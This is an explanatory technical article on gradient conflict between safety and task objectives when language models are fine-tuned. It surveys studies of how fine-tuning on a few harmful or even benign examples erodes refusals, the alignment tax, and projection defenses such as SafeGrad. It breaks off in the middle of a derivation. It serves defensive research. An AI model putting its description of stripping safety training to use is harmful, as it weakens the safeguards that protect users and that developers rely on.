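# Gradient conflict between safety and capability objectives in language model fine-tuning

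## Two objectives trained into one set of weights

Developers want a chat model to be good at tasks such as coding or arithmetic and to refuse requests for dangerous help. Both behaviours depend on the same weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the network, and training for one can damage the other. One proposed explanation is gradient conflict, in which the change to the weights that best serves one goal partly works against the other. If this explanation is right, developers can measure the conflict during training and correct for it.

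### Losses, gradients and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. The developer chooses a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on the data and low when it does well. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the data are prompts paired with the responses the developer wants, and the loss on an example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that response. The loss is about 0.69 when the probability is 0.5 and about 0.11 when it is 0.9.

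For each weight there is a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little and the others stayed put. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. It points in the direction in which the loss climbs fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. With $\theta$ for the weights, $g$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for a small positive step size, one gradient step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g.$$

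A training run repeats this step, often hundreds or thousands of times, computing a fresh gradient on a small batch of examples each time.

Preference training works from comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and the language model then trains to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. Each of its examples holds a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, and the loss, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) give it in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, is the average of

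$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before preference training, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the frozen copy. Like SFT, DPO has a loss with a gradient, so two DPO objectives can conflict in the same way as two SFT objectives.

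Many experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed, trains two thin matrices for each large weight matrix, and adds their product to it. This restricts the directions in which fine-tuning can change the model.

### Refusals lost, and abilities lost

The trade-off shows up in two situations. In one, a customer fine-tunes a model that has already had safety training, and its refusals weaken. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads data and the provider trains and hosts the model. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. Afterward, 88.8% of the model's answers to harmful instructions got the worst possible rating.

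Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, a less expected result that the gradient-conflict literature set out to explain. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over ordinary instruction-following datasets. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 prohibited categories, and GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. After fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, the share of answers rated 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. After fine-tuning on Dolly, a similar dataset, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama-2. Larger step sizes and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training or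 that helpfulness and harmlessness might be inherently in tension, but they did not decide between the two explanations.

More recent models have the same weakness, though not with every dataset. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, all on benign data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. One of their examples is a request for instructions on robbing a bank. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses it; after 200 LoRA steps on 1,600 Alpaca examples, the model starts on a numbered plan for the heist; after the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it still refuses. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 of its LoRA runs on the seven main models, while mathematics and medical questions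 mostly did not. (OLMo-2-13B was the exception, losing 23 to 35 points to GSM8K.)

The same experiments provide some evidence against the forgetting hypothesis. Cao and colleagues fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier on a model's internal states, to tell harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. The probe worked as well as before at the last token of the request in all 138 fine-tuned models. So the models had not lost the distinction, at least in the sense that a probe can detect, but they acted on it less.

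Papers in this area measure safety on scales that look similar but differ. The attack success rate is the percentage of harmful requests that a model complies with, with or without an added attack. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute it with a language model as judge, on the benchmark from Qi and colleagues' work. A harmful score can be an average of ratings from 1 to 5, as in Qi and colleagues' study, or a percentage. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) use the percentage of answers to 1,000 harmful prompts that a classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, flags as unsafe. Because the prompts and judges differ, the same percentage does not mean the same thing in different papers.

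The training method matters as well. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, on 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, the rate ended at 2.4%. With 5,000 examples, the rates were much closer, at 71.2% for full fine-tuning and 44.8% for LoRA. The two set-ups also used different step sizes and batch sizes, so LoRA's low rank may not explain the whole difference, but a result from a short LoRA run is clearly weak evidence about full fine-tuning.

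Conversely, training a capable model to be safer can make it worse at other things. This loss is called the alignment tax, which *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces to work by Amanda Askell and colleagues in 2021. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as a model's score on a general evaluation before safety training minus its score afterwards. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples. With SFT, its score on the safety benchmark StrongReject rose from 56.6 to 97.3, but its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions exactly, fell from 67.3 to 57.1. DPO gave about the same safety score and an IFEval score of 41.2.

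The tax was uneven, however. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only one point after SFT, and the score on the hard science questions of GPQA rose slightly. Sun and colleagues describe interference between gradients as one of several sources of the tax, which also include the choice of data and badly calibrated refusals. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, treats the tax as a set of trade-offs that depend on how one trains and tests, and argues against assuming that the loss is unavoidable.

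Both situations can occur in a single pipeline. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that models became less safe as they were trained to reason at length. Subsequent safety training brought the harmful score back down but reduced accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Of the two safety datasets compared, the one with direct refusals restored more safety but reduced accuracy more.

### When two gradients conflict

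Call the gradient of the loss on the customer's or developer's task data the task gradient, $g_{\text{task}}$, and the gradient of the loss on safety data, usually harmful requests paired with refusals, the safety gradient, $g_{\text{safe}}$. Suppose the model takes one step on the task alone. For a small step, the safety loss changes in proportion to its own slopes, so

$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta - \eta g_{\text{task}}) \approx L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) - \eta \langle g_{\text{safe}}, g_{\text{task}} \rangle.$$

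The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The task step also lowers the safety loss if the inner product is positive, but raises it if the inner product is negative, in which case the gradients conflict. Because the inner product is symmetric, a safety step of the same size $\eta$ would then raise the task loss by the same amount. The approximation leaves out terms of order $\eta^2$, which depend on how the gradients change during the step.

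Researchers usually report the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine has the same sign as the inner product and ranges from −1 (exactly opposed) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (the same direction). The definition of conflict as a negative cosine comes from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), whose experiments were on image recognition and simulated robots.

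A model with two weights illustrates this. Let the task gradient be (2, −1) and the safety gradient (0, 1). Their inner product is 2 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = −1, and their lengths are √5 and 1, so their cosine is about −0.45. A task step lowers the first weight by $2\eta$ and raises the second by $\eta$. To first order, the task loss falls by $5\eta$ and the safety loss increases by $\eta$, because the safety loss depends only on the second weight and increases with it.

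Suppose the developer adds the two gradients before taking the step. The sum is (2, 0), so the second weight does not change, the safety loss stays the same to first order, and the task loss still falls by $4\eta$. The developer can also multiply the safety gradient by a trade-off weight $\rho$ before adding it.

| Trade-off weight $\rho$ | Combined gradient | Change in task loss | Change in safety loss |
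|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, −1) | $-5\eta$ | $+\eta$ |
| 1 | (2, 0) | $-4\eta$ | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | $-3\eta$ | $-\eta$ |
| 5 | (2, 4) | 0 | $-4\eta$ |
| 6 | (2, 5) | $+\eta$ | $-5\eta$ |

Both losses fall for any $\rho$ between 1 and 5, even though the gradients conflict throughout. Conflict only means that a step on one objective alone will increase the other's loss.

### Weighted sums and the Pareto front

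Adding the gradients with a fixed $\rho$ is the same as training on a single weighted sum of the losses, $L_{\text{task}} + \rho L_{\text{safe}}$, which is called linear scalarization. Mixing safety examples into a fine-tuning dataset does roughly the same thing, with the proportion of safety examples acting as $\rho$. Qi and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca. Without safety examples, 31.8% of answers received the worst rating. That share fell to 21.8% with 250 safety examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. It was 5.5% before any fine-tuning, so adding more of this particular safety data did not restore the original level.

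Comparing models on two objectives requires a definition of "better" that does not depend on $\rho$. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both losses and strictly better on one. A model that no other dominates is Pareto optimal, and the pairs of losses that these models achieve form the Pareto front. Moving along the front to lower one loss always raises the other. If a model is off the front, other weights would improve one loss without worsening the other.

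Gradient methods use only the slopes at the current weights, so they can look only for a weaker property than Pareto optimality. A point is Pareto-critical (or Pareto-stationary) if, to first order, no small step lowers all the losses at once. Equivalently, some weighted average of the gradients is zero. With two objectives, this requires that either one gradient is zero or the two point in exactly opposite directions. The two-weight example is therefore not at a Pareto-critical point, as the row for $\rho = 2$ shows. Every Pareto-optimal point in the interior of the weight space is Pareto-critical, but the converse can fail, and it is not guaranteed for neural networks, whose losses have a complicated shape.

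Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* that minimizing the weighted sum can reach only the convex parts of the front. On a plot with one loss on each axis, the ideal outcome is at the lower left. Where the front curves in towards that corner, each point can be reached with some value of $\rho$. Where it bulges away, the minimum of the weighted sum jumps to one end or the other, and no value of $\rho$ yields the compromises in between. How much this matters for safety training depends on the shape of the front, which the theory does not determine.

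### One step and a finished model

The inner product describes one step from one setting of the weights, whereas the alignment tax and the loss of refusals are differences between whole models, often hundreds of steps apart. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) define a tax for each case in their paper on *SAVeR²*, a method for training reasoning models to be safe. Their tax on a single step is $-\eta$ times the inner product of the safety and reasoning gradients, plus terms of order $\eta^2$. Their tax on a finished model is the drop in its reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training. Deriving the finished model's tax from the single-step tax requires adding up many steps, each with different gradients, and the small terms accumulate too. The measure also changes from loss on training examples to answers on a benchmark.

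The sign of the inner product can be misleading. Suppose training on the weighted sum reaches a point where the combined gradient is zero but neither objective's own gradient is. Then $g_{\text{task}} = -\rho g_{\text{safe}}$ and the cosine is exactly −1, the strongest conflict possible, even though this point may well be the best compromise available for that $\rho$. Yu and colleagues wrote that conflicting gradients are not harmful on their own. In their account, the damage occurs when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply, because a step then improves the dominant task less than estimated and harms the other more than estimated.

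In two studies outside safety training, gradient conflict was a poor predictor of results. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted conflicting pairs of gradients throughout training and found that their presence did not correlate well with performance. *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* (2026) examined 63 training configurations of models that both interpret and generate content in several media. Conflict a quarter of the way through training poorly predicted the final balance between the two abilities. Neither study concerned refusals, so they are only a reason for caution about using conflict to predict the results of safety training.

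Guo and colleagues ran a more direct, though imperfect, test for refusals. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled the gradient of openly harmful data, a stand-in for opposition to the safety gradient, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 that resembled it least. The attack success rate reached 52.7%, against 76.2% for 100 randomly chosen examples, so avoiding the gradients most similar to harmful data prevented only about a third of the damage.

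## How far safety and task gradients oppose each other

Yi and colleagues studied how gradient conflict depends on the training data. They mixed openly harmful examples into an ordinary fine-tuning dataset and computed the cosine between the gradient on the mixture and the gradient on safety data. The harmful ratio is the share of harmful examples in the mixture.

| Harmful ratio | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
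|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

Without harmful data, the safety and task gradients were nearly orthogonal, with a slightly positive cosine similarity. They conflicted when the data included harmful examples, and the conflict grew with the share of those examples. In a run with 25% harmful data, the cosine similarity stayed negative throughout training.

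Yi and colleagues do not state which model, safety loss or point in training the table's figures come from. Their default model was Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model from Google, which they fine-tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples. The default task was SST2, labeling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. One of their two safety losses was the usual loss on refusals. The other penalizes the model when its predictions on harmful prompts move away from those of the original chat model. The gradient of this second loss is exactly zero before training, because the two models are then identical, so any figures based on it must come from later in a run.

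### How much a small cosine matters

A cosine of −0.16 means that a small step on purely harmful data raises the safety loss 16% as fast as the worst possible step of the same length. This opposition is weak, given that Yi and colleagues took the harmful and safety examples from the same collection, so the requests were similar and the answers opposite. When 25% of the data is harmful, the safety loss rises only 5% as fast as in the worst case.

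The cosine between two random directions among $n$ weights averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.001 for a million weights. If gradients were random directions, even 0.02 would be far from chance. They are not random, and if most of their length lies in a hundred or so directions, the standard deviation is nearer 0.1 and both 0.02 and −0.05 could be noise. The table has no error bars, so its steady trend is better evidence than any single value.

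An average can also hide a few strongly opposed examples. If 19 examples in a batch of 20 each have an inner product of +1 with the safety gradient and the last has −15, the total is +4 and the batch shows no conflict. Once the model has learned the 19 easy examples, their gradients shrink and the last example's gradient dominates the batch.

Something like this may have happened in Yi and colleagues' experiments. A straight line between the first two cosines in the table crosses zero at a harmful ratio of about 7%, so at 5% there should be no conflict on average. Yet plain fine-tuning of Gemma with 5% harmful data gave a harmful score of 34.9%, compared with 3.1% when the training data also included 100 safety examples. The sentiment task is easy, so the harmful examples may have supplied most of the gradient after the first few passes, though they did not test this. Scoring each example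 separately avoids the problem, and Sun and colleagues do this for the reasoning data in SAVeR².

### A few directions in the safety gradient

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found more conflict than Yi and colleagues did. They report that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace (a few directions account for most of them), while task gradients spread over many more directions. The two subspaces are often negatively correlated, and a single safety example is enough to estimate the main safety direction.

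Detailed measurements of the safety gradient appear in a companion study with the same first author, by Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*. The gradient for one weight matrix is itself a matrix, and a singular value decomposition splits it into components, each with its own direction and strength. If the strengths are $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r$, the share of the gradient's squared length in the strongest $k$ components is

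$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_r^2}.$$

The strongest 20 components held 86% of the safety gradient in Llama-2-7B-Chat, 92% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 94% in Mistral-7B-Instruct and 95% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Twenty is a small number for these models, whose matrices have thousands of rows and columns. Adding the 20 strongest components back into models damaged by harmful fine-tuning returned refusals to about their earlier level.

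Some of this concentration is automatic. On a single example, the gradient of a weight matrix has rank no higher than the number of tokens, so any short answer yields a low-rank gradient, whether or not it is a refusal. Safety gradients therefore need to be compared with gradients from ordinary data. Guo and colleagues did this with 100 safety examples and 100 science questions, building a matrix from the individual examples' gradients for each set. The strongest direction in each block of weights held 49% of the total for safety and 27% for science, and the estimated ranks were 8 and 11. Safety gradients were more concentrated, but by less than the contrast between a narrow safety subspace and a broad task subspace suggests.

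As evidence for the claim about a single example, *Safety at One Shot* compares the gradient of one refusal with the average gradient over a set built from 256 harmful instructions and refusals. The overlap between their main directions, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across three refusals and four models. This score ignores sign, so a gradient and its exact opposite would score 1. The results therefore show that the two gradients lie along similar axes, but not whether they point the same way or opposite ways.

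Training on one example gives more direct evidence of how far the gradients oppose each other. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Samsum, a dataset of dialogue summaries, raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 30.9%. Ten passes over a single refusal then brought the rate to zero, and the model's summaries were as good as before. In another test, the result depended on which refusal was used. A version of Llama-2 complied with 95.2% of harmful requests after training on 100 harmful examples. A general refusal about bypassing security checks reduced that rate to zero, while a refusal about malware reduced it to 16.4% and one about financial advice to 15.2%.

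### Why the results for harmless data differ

Yi and colleagues found no conflict on harmless data, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that safety and task gradients often conflict in aligned models. Both could be right, because the cosine of 0.02 that Yi and colleagues reported is probably an average, and the gradients could still conflict at many individual steps. If the cosine varied from step to step around a mean of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.05, it would be negative at about a third of the steps.

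The two papers also measure different things, since Yi and colleagues compare whole gradients and Zhang and colleagues compare subspaces. If only a small part of a task gradient lies within the main safety directions, but that part points almost directly against them, the cosine would be strongly negative within the subspace and close to zero for the whole gradients. This may also be why *Safety at One Shot* describes the main safety directions as "nearly opposite" to harmful gradients, even though Yi and colleagues' cosine for purely harmful data is only −0.16.

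The choice of task is another possible explanation. Labeling film reviews requires very short answers, and Cao and colleagues' experiments showed how much harmless datasets differ in their effect on refusals. In *Safety at One Shot*, training on mathematics problems raised Llama-3.1's attack success rate from 1.5% to 7.6%, while training on database queries raised it to 18.5%. But the task cannot be the whole explanation, because Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) also used SST2 in *NeuronGuard*, with a Llama model and a different safety loss, and found conflict in a large fraction of steps. Deciding between these explanations would require both kinds of measurement on one model, with the same task and safety data.

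### Noise, optimizers and the choice of data

Training computes gradients on small batches (10 examples each in Yi and colleagues' work), and sampling noise pulls the measured cosine towards zero. If noise makes up three quarters of the squared length of both gradients, the measured cosine is only about a quarter of the true one, so a measured cosine of −0.05 could reflect a true cosine of −0.2. Cosines from different batch sizes are therefore hard to compare, and measured conflict tends to be stronger with larger batches, even for the same model.

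The effect of a task step on the safety loss also depends on the optimizer. The inner product predicts the effect of a plain gradient step, but most language-model training, including Yi and colleagues', uses Adam or a variant of it. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so weights with small gradients move further than they would in a plain step. On the first step, all weights move by the same amount, each against the sign of its gradient. For example, if the task gradient is (3, −1) and the safety gradient is (1, 2), their inner product is +1, so a plain step of size $\eta$ lowers the safety loss by $\eta$. Adam's first step changes the weights by $(-\eta, +\eta)$, which raises the safety loss by $\eta$.

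The cosine also depends on which weights are included. The layers with the largest gradients have the most influence on the cosine over a whole model, so its sign can differ from that of the cosine in a particular layer. In standard LoRA, one of the two low-rank matrices starts at zero, which makes the other's gradient zero, so the cosine at the first training step reflects only the matrix that started at zero.

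The measured conflict also depends on the choice of safety data. *Two to Tango* (2026) deliberately searches a pool of safety examples for ones that the model is preserving poorly and whose gradients conflict with the task. This is sensible for a defense, since those are the refusals most at risk. But the same model and task would show less conflict against a random sample from the pool, so a cosine means little without a description of the safety data.

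Processing the cosines afterwards can change their signs. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares gradients for 800 examples, half insecure code and half similar code written for teaching, on one attention layer with more than 26 million values. It then subtracts each column's average from the entries in that column of the cosine table. Each column now sums to zero, so some entries must be negative even if all 800 gradients point in roughly the same direction. The adjusted values can show which examples resemble each other more than average, but a negative value does not mean that training on one example would harm the other.

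### Conflict in individual attention heads

A cosine is useful to developers if it helps them predict which updates will do damage. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this for the alignment tax by looking at attention heads, the parallel units within each layer that control how much information passes from earlier tokens to the current one. Its method, CAST, gives every head a conflict score before safety training begins.

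The score has two parts. The first, $O(h)$, measures how far the safety gradient and the gradient on general-knowledge questions oppose each other in head $h$:

$$O(h) = \frac{1 - \cos(g_{\text{safe}}(h), g_{\text{task}}(h))}{2}.$$

It is 0 when the gradients agree completely, 0.5 at right angles and 1 when they are exactly opposed. The second part measures what the head does. Cai and colleagues switched off each head in turn and recorded how much the model's accuracy and its refusals changed. They ranked the heads on both changes, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and combined the results:

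$$S(h) = \exp(r_{\text{gen}}(h) - r_{\text{safe}}(h)), \qquad C(h) = O(h)\,S(h).$$

Here $r_{\text{gen}}$ is the rank for general accuracy and $r_{\text{safe}}$ the rank for refusals. A head with a cosine of −0.2 and ranks of 0.9 and 0.1 scores about 1.34. With a cosine of 0.2 and the ranks reversed, it would score about 0.18. $S(h)$ is included because a conflict in a head the model hardly uses should do little harm.

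Cai and colleagues used 500 MMLU questions and 500 harmful prompts to compute the gradients and run the switching-off tests. Few heads scored high, and most of those were in the middle and later layers. The team then sorted the heads into four equal groups by score and gave the model safety training on 10,000 examples, updating one group and freezing the rest. Because the groups are the same size, differences between them come from which heads the training changes, not how many.

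Each cell in the table contains two percentages, both averaged over three training runs. The first is average accuracy on four tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the second is the average rate of resisting harmful prompts on three benchmarks.

| Heads trained | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
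| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

The choice of heads mattered: training the highest-conflict quarter of heads lowered accuracy by 10 points on Llama, 22 on Qwen and 16 on Mistral, while training the lowest-conflict quarter lowered it by 5, 4 and 3. Compared with training every head, though, most of the benefit came from training fewer heads. On Llama, a random quarter recovered 21 of the 25 points that the lowest-conflict quarter recovered. Skipping the high-conflict heads also left Qwen 7 points less safe than training every head did, and Mistral 8 points less safe.

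Some of the lost accuracy reflects a change in how the model responds rather than lost knowledge. After training on all heads, a model gave a wrong number for a simple word problem about frogs without showing any steps, and refused to calculate a babysitter's pay. The lowest-conflict version worked through both problems correctly.

### Whether the conflict score predicts the damage

For each group of heads, Cai and colleagues divided the accuracy lost by the safety gained and correlated this ratio with the group's average score. The correlation for the combined score was 0.95 on Llama, 0.73 on Qwen and 0.95 on Mistral. For gradient opposition alone, it was 0.96, 0.62 and 0.77. Each correlation is based on only four points, so it has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. When the ratio included only accuracy lost on MMLU, gradient opposition alone did worse,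 with a correlation of −0.13 on Llama.

Cai and colleagues conclude that the score needs both gradient conflict and sensitivity, but their detailed results give more support to gradient conflict. In all three models, training the quarter of heads with the least gradient opposition reduced accuracy the least. Average accuracy was then 60.5% on Llama, 73.8% on Qwen and 33.1% on Mistral, about the same as with the combined score. Choosing heads by sensitivity alone failed on Qwen, where accuracy fell to 53.6%. Gradient conflict therefore seems to have provided most of the information useful for choosing a safe group of heads to train, though it did not reliably predict exactly how much accuracy would fall.

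These results also show how much variation between heads a whole-model cosine can hide. When $O(h)$ is converted back to a cosine, the average in Llama was about −0.26 in the most opposed quarter of heads and +0.34 in the least opposed quarter. The corresponding averages were −0.14 and +0.18 in Qwen, and −0.22 and +0.32 in Mistral.

If conflict causes the damage, removing it should close the accuracy gap between high-scoring and low-scoring heads. Cai and colleagues repeated the training with PCGrad, Yu and colleagues' method for projecting away the conflicting part of a gradient. The gap shrank from 5.3 points to 2.8 on Llama and from 13.3 to 1.6 on Mistral, but stayed at 18.5 on Qwen. Conflict may therefore explain much of the gap on Llama and Mistral, but something else caused it on Qwen. The Mistral result is also hard to attribute to conflict alone, because the trained model scored higher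 on MMLU than the original, which suggests that it also learned from the MMLU questions used for the projection.

The conflict scores depended on the data used to compute them. When Cai and colleagues recomputed the scores from 100 MMLU questions instead of 500, the lowest-conflict quarter was still the best one to train in both models they tested. But on Qwen the highest-conflict quarter came within a point of it, at 73.9%, compared with 54.8% when the scores came from 500 questions. With scores from 100 GSM8K mathematics problems, the lowest-conflict quarter was no longer the best in either model. On Llama it was the worst of the four, at 54.7%, while the third quarter reached 62.1%. On Qwen the second quarter did best. Cai and colleagues suggest that switching off one head rarely breaks a chain of reasoning, because other heads can compensate, so the test underrates heads that matter for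 mathematics.

CAST also covers only the query matrices, one of several sets of weights in each attention head. It leaves out the feed-forward blocks, which hold most of a model's weights and where Guo and colleagues found the largest change. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the gradients for refusals became far more sensitive to one direction in the last layer's feed-forward block. The measured curvature rose 11.2-fold for refusals, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions.

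## Removing the part of a task update that harms safety

One remedy is to subtract the part of a task gradient that points against safety before changing the weights. SafeGrad, a defense by Yi and colleagues, does this. It is meant for companies that sell fine-tuning, whose customers may mix harmful examples into their data. It requires a small trusted set of safety examples.

### One SafeGrad step

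Each training step runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of the customer's data and compute the task gradient $g_{\text{task}}$.
2. Draw a batch of safety data and compute the safety gradient $g_{\text{safe}}$.
3. Compute the inner product of the two. If it is zero or positive, leave the task gradient alone.
4. If it is negative, project the task gradient:

$$g'_{\text{task}} = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{\langle g_{\text{task}}, g_{\text{safe}} \rangle}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}.$$

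5. Add $\rho$ times the safety gradient and update the weights with the result.

In the two-weight example, the task gradient is (2, −1) and the safety gradient is (0, 1). Their inner product is −1 and the safety gradient's squared length is 1, so the projection turns (2, −1) into (2, 0). With $\rho = 1$, the final gradient is (2, 0) + (0, 1) = (2, 1). A small step then lowers the task loss by $3\eta$ and the safety loss by $\eta$, to first order. (A plain weighted sum gives the same update with $\rho = 2$.)

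SafeGrad's projection comes from PCGrad, a method Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020. PCGrad corrects the gradient of every objective, but SafeGrad gives safety priority by correcting only the task gradient.

Projection usually removes very little of the task gradient. If the cosine between the gradients is $c$, the projected gradient keeps a fraction $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$ of its length. In the two-weight example, the cosine is −0.45 and the gradient loses 11% of its length. At −0.16, the strongest average conflict that Yi and colleagues measured, it loses 1.3%. These small losses help explain why projection does little harm to task performance, but it is less clear that removing so little could explain a large gain in safety.

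The correction is also exact only for the current safety batch and a plain gradient step. Yi and colleagues trained with a version of Adam, so the step actually taken may still raise the safety loss. They show that the cosine after projection stays at zero throughout a run, but the formula guarantees this whether or not the model remains safe.

### How well SafeGrad preserves refusals

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT on 1,000 customer examples, of which 5% to 25% were harmful, and gave each defense that needed safety data the same 100 safety examples. Training ran for ten passes, or 1,000 steps, with $\rho = 1$. The table gives the harmful score, the percentage of answers flagged as unsafe, when the task was SST2. SafeInstr mixes the safety examples into the customer's data. Lisa alternates between the two datasets and penalizes large changes to the weights. PTST fine-tunes without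 a safety prompt and adds one when the model is used.

| Harmful ratio | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 | 49.4 |
| Lisa | 13.1 | 26.8 | 36.5 | 43.3 | 44.5 | 32.8 |
| SafeInstr | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 | 22.8 |
| PTST | 3.7 | 7.3 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 19.7 | 11.7 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

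Mixing in safety data worked as well as SafeGrad when 5% of the data was harmful, but got much worse as that share grew, while SafeGrad's score barely changed. Average task accuracy was 93.7% with SafeGrad and 94.3% with plain fine-tuning. The results were similar on the two larger models. SafeGrad's average harmful score was 2.9% on Llama-3-8B and 5.8% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 53.1% and 45.5% for plain fine-tuning. On Gemma, SafeGrad's harmful score was 3.9% when the task was sorting news articles by topic and 3.8% when it was GSM8K mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K was 66.2% with SafeGrad and 60.0% with plain fine-tuning, and Yi and colleagues do not explain the gain.

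However, the comparison with SafeInstr does not isolate the effect of projection. SafeInstr mixes 100 safety examples with 1,000 customer examples, so about one training example in eleven is a refusal. SafeGrad draws a separate safety batch at every step and, with $\rho = 1$, gives its average loss the same weight as the customer's. If that batch also holds ten examples, SafeGrad uses each safety example about 100 times during training, while SafeInstr uses each one ten times. Safety would then get roughly ten times the weight before any projection. The natural control would use the same two batches and the same $\rho$ without the projection, but Yi and colleagues report no such run.

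### Two safety losses

SafeGrad's defense also depends on which loss produces the safety gradient. The standard choice is the loss on refusals. Yi and colleagues prefer a loss based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With $\theta_0$ for the weights before fine-tuning, it is the average over the safety data $x$ of

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\theta_0}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,P_{\theta}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

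This compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token.

SafeGrad's harmful score was 11.7% with the refusal loss and 4.4% with the KL loss. The other figures in that comparison match the runs with 20% harmful data, where plain fine-tuning scored 54.1% and SafeInstr 32.7%. SafeGrad therefore achieved most of its improvement over plain fine-tuning without the KL loss. The KL version used nearly twice as much compute, measured as GPU memory multiplied by time (27.7 gigabyte-hours against 14.4), because it also has to run the original model.

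The KL loss mattered far more when safety data were scarce. With only ten safety examples, the harmful score was 4.6% with the KL loss and 31.5% with the refusal loss. Using 200 examples lowered the KL loss's score only slightly, to 3.9%. Plain fine-tuning scored 51.0% at the default harmful ratio of 10%. SafeGrad applied the same projection rule with both losses, so projection against a poor safety gradient gives limited protection. Yi and colleagues attribute the gap to the amount of information in each example. A refusal specifies one token at each position, while the original model's output specifies a probability for every token.

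### Why the KL gradient starts at zero

The KL gradient is zero before fine-tuning, when the trained model and the original are identical. To see this for a single prediction, let $p_i$ be the original model's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ the probability under the model in training. The gradient of the KL divergence is

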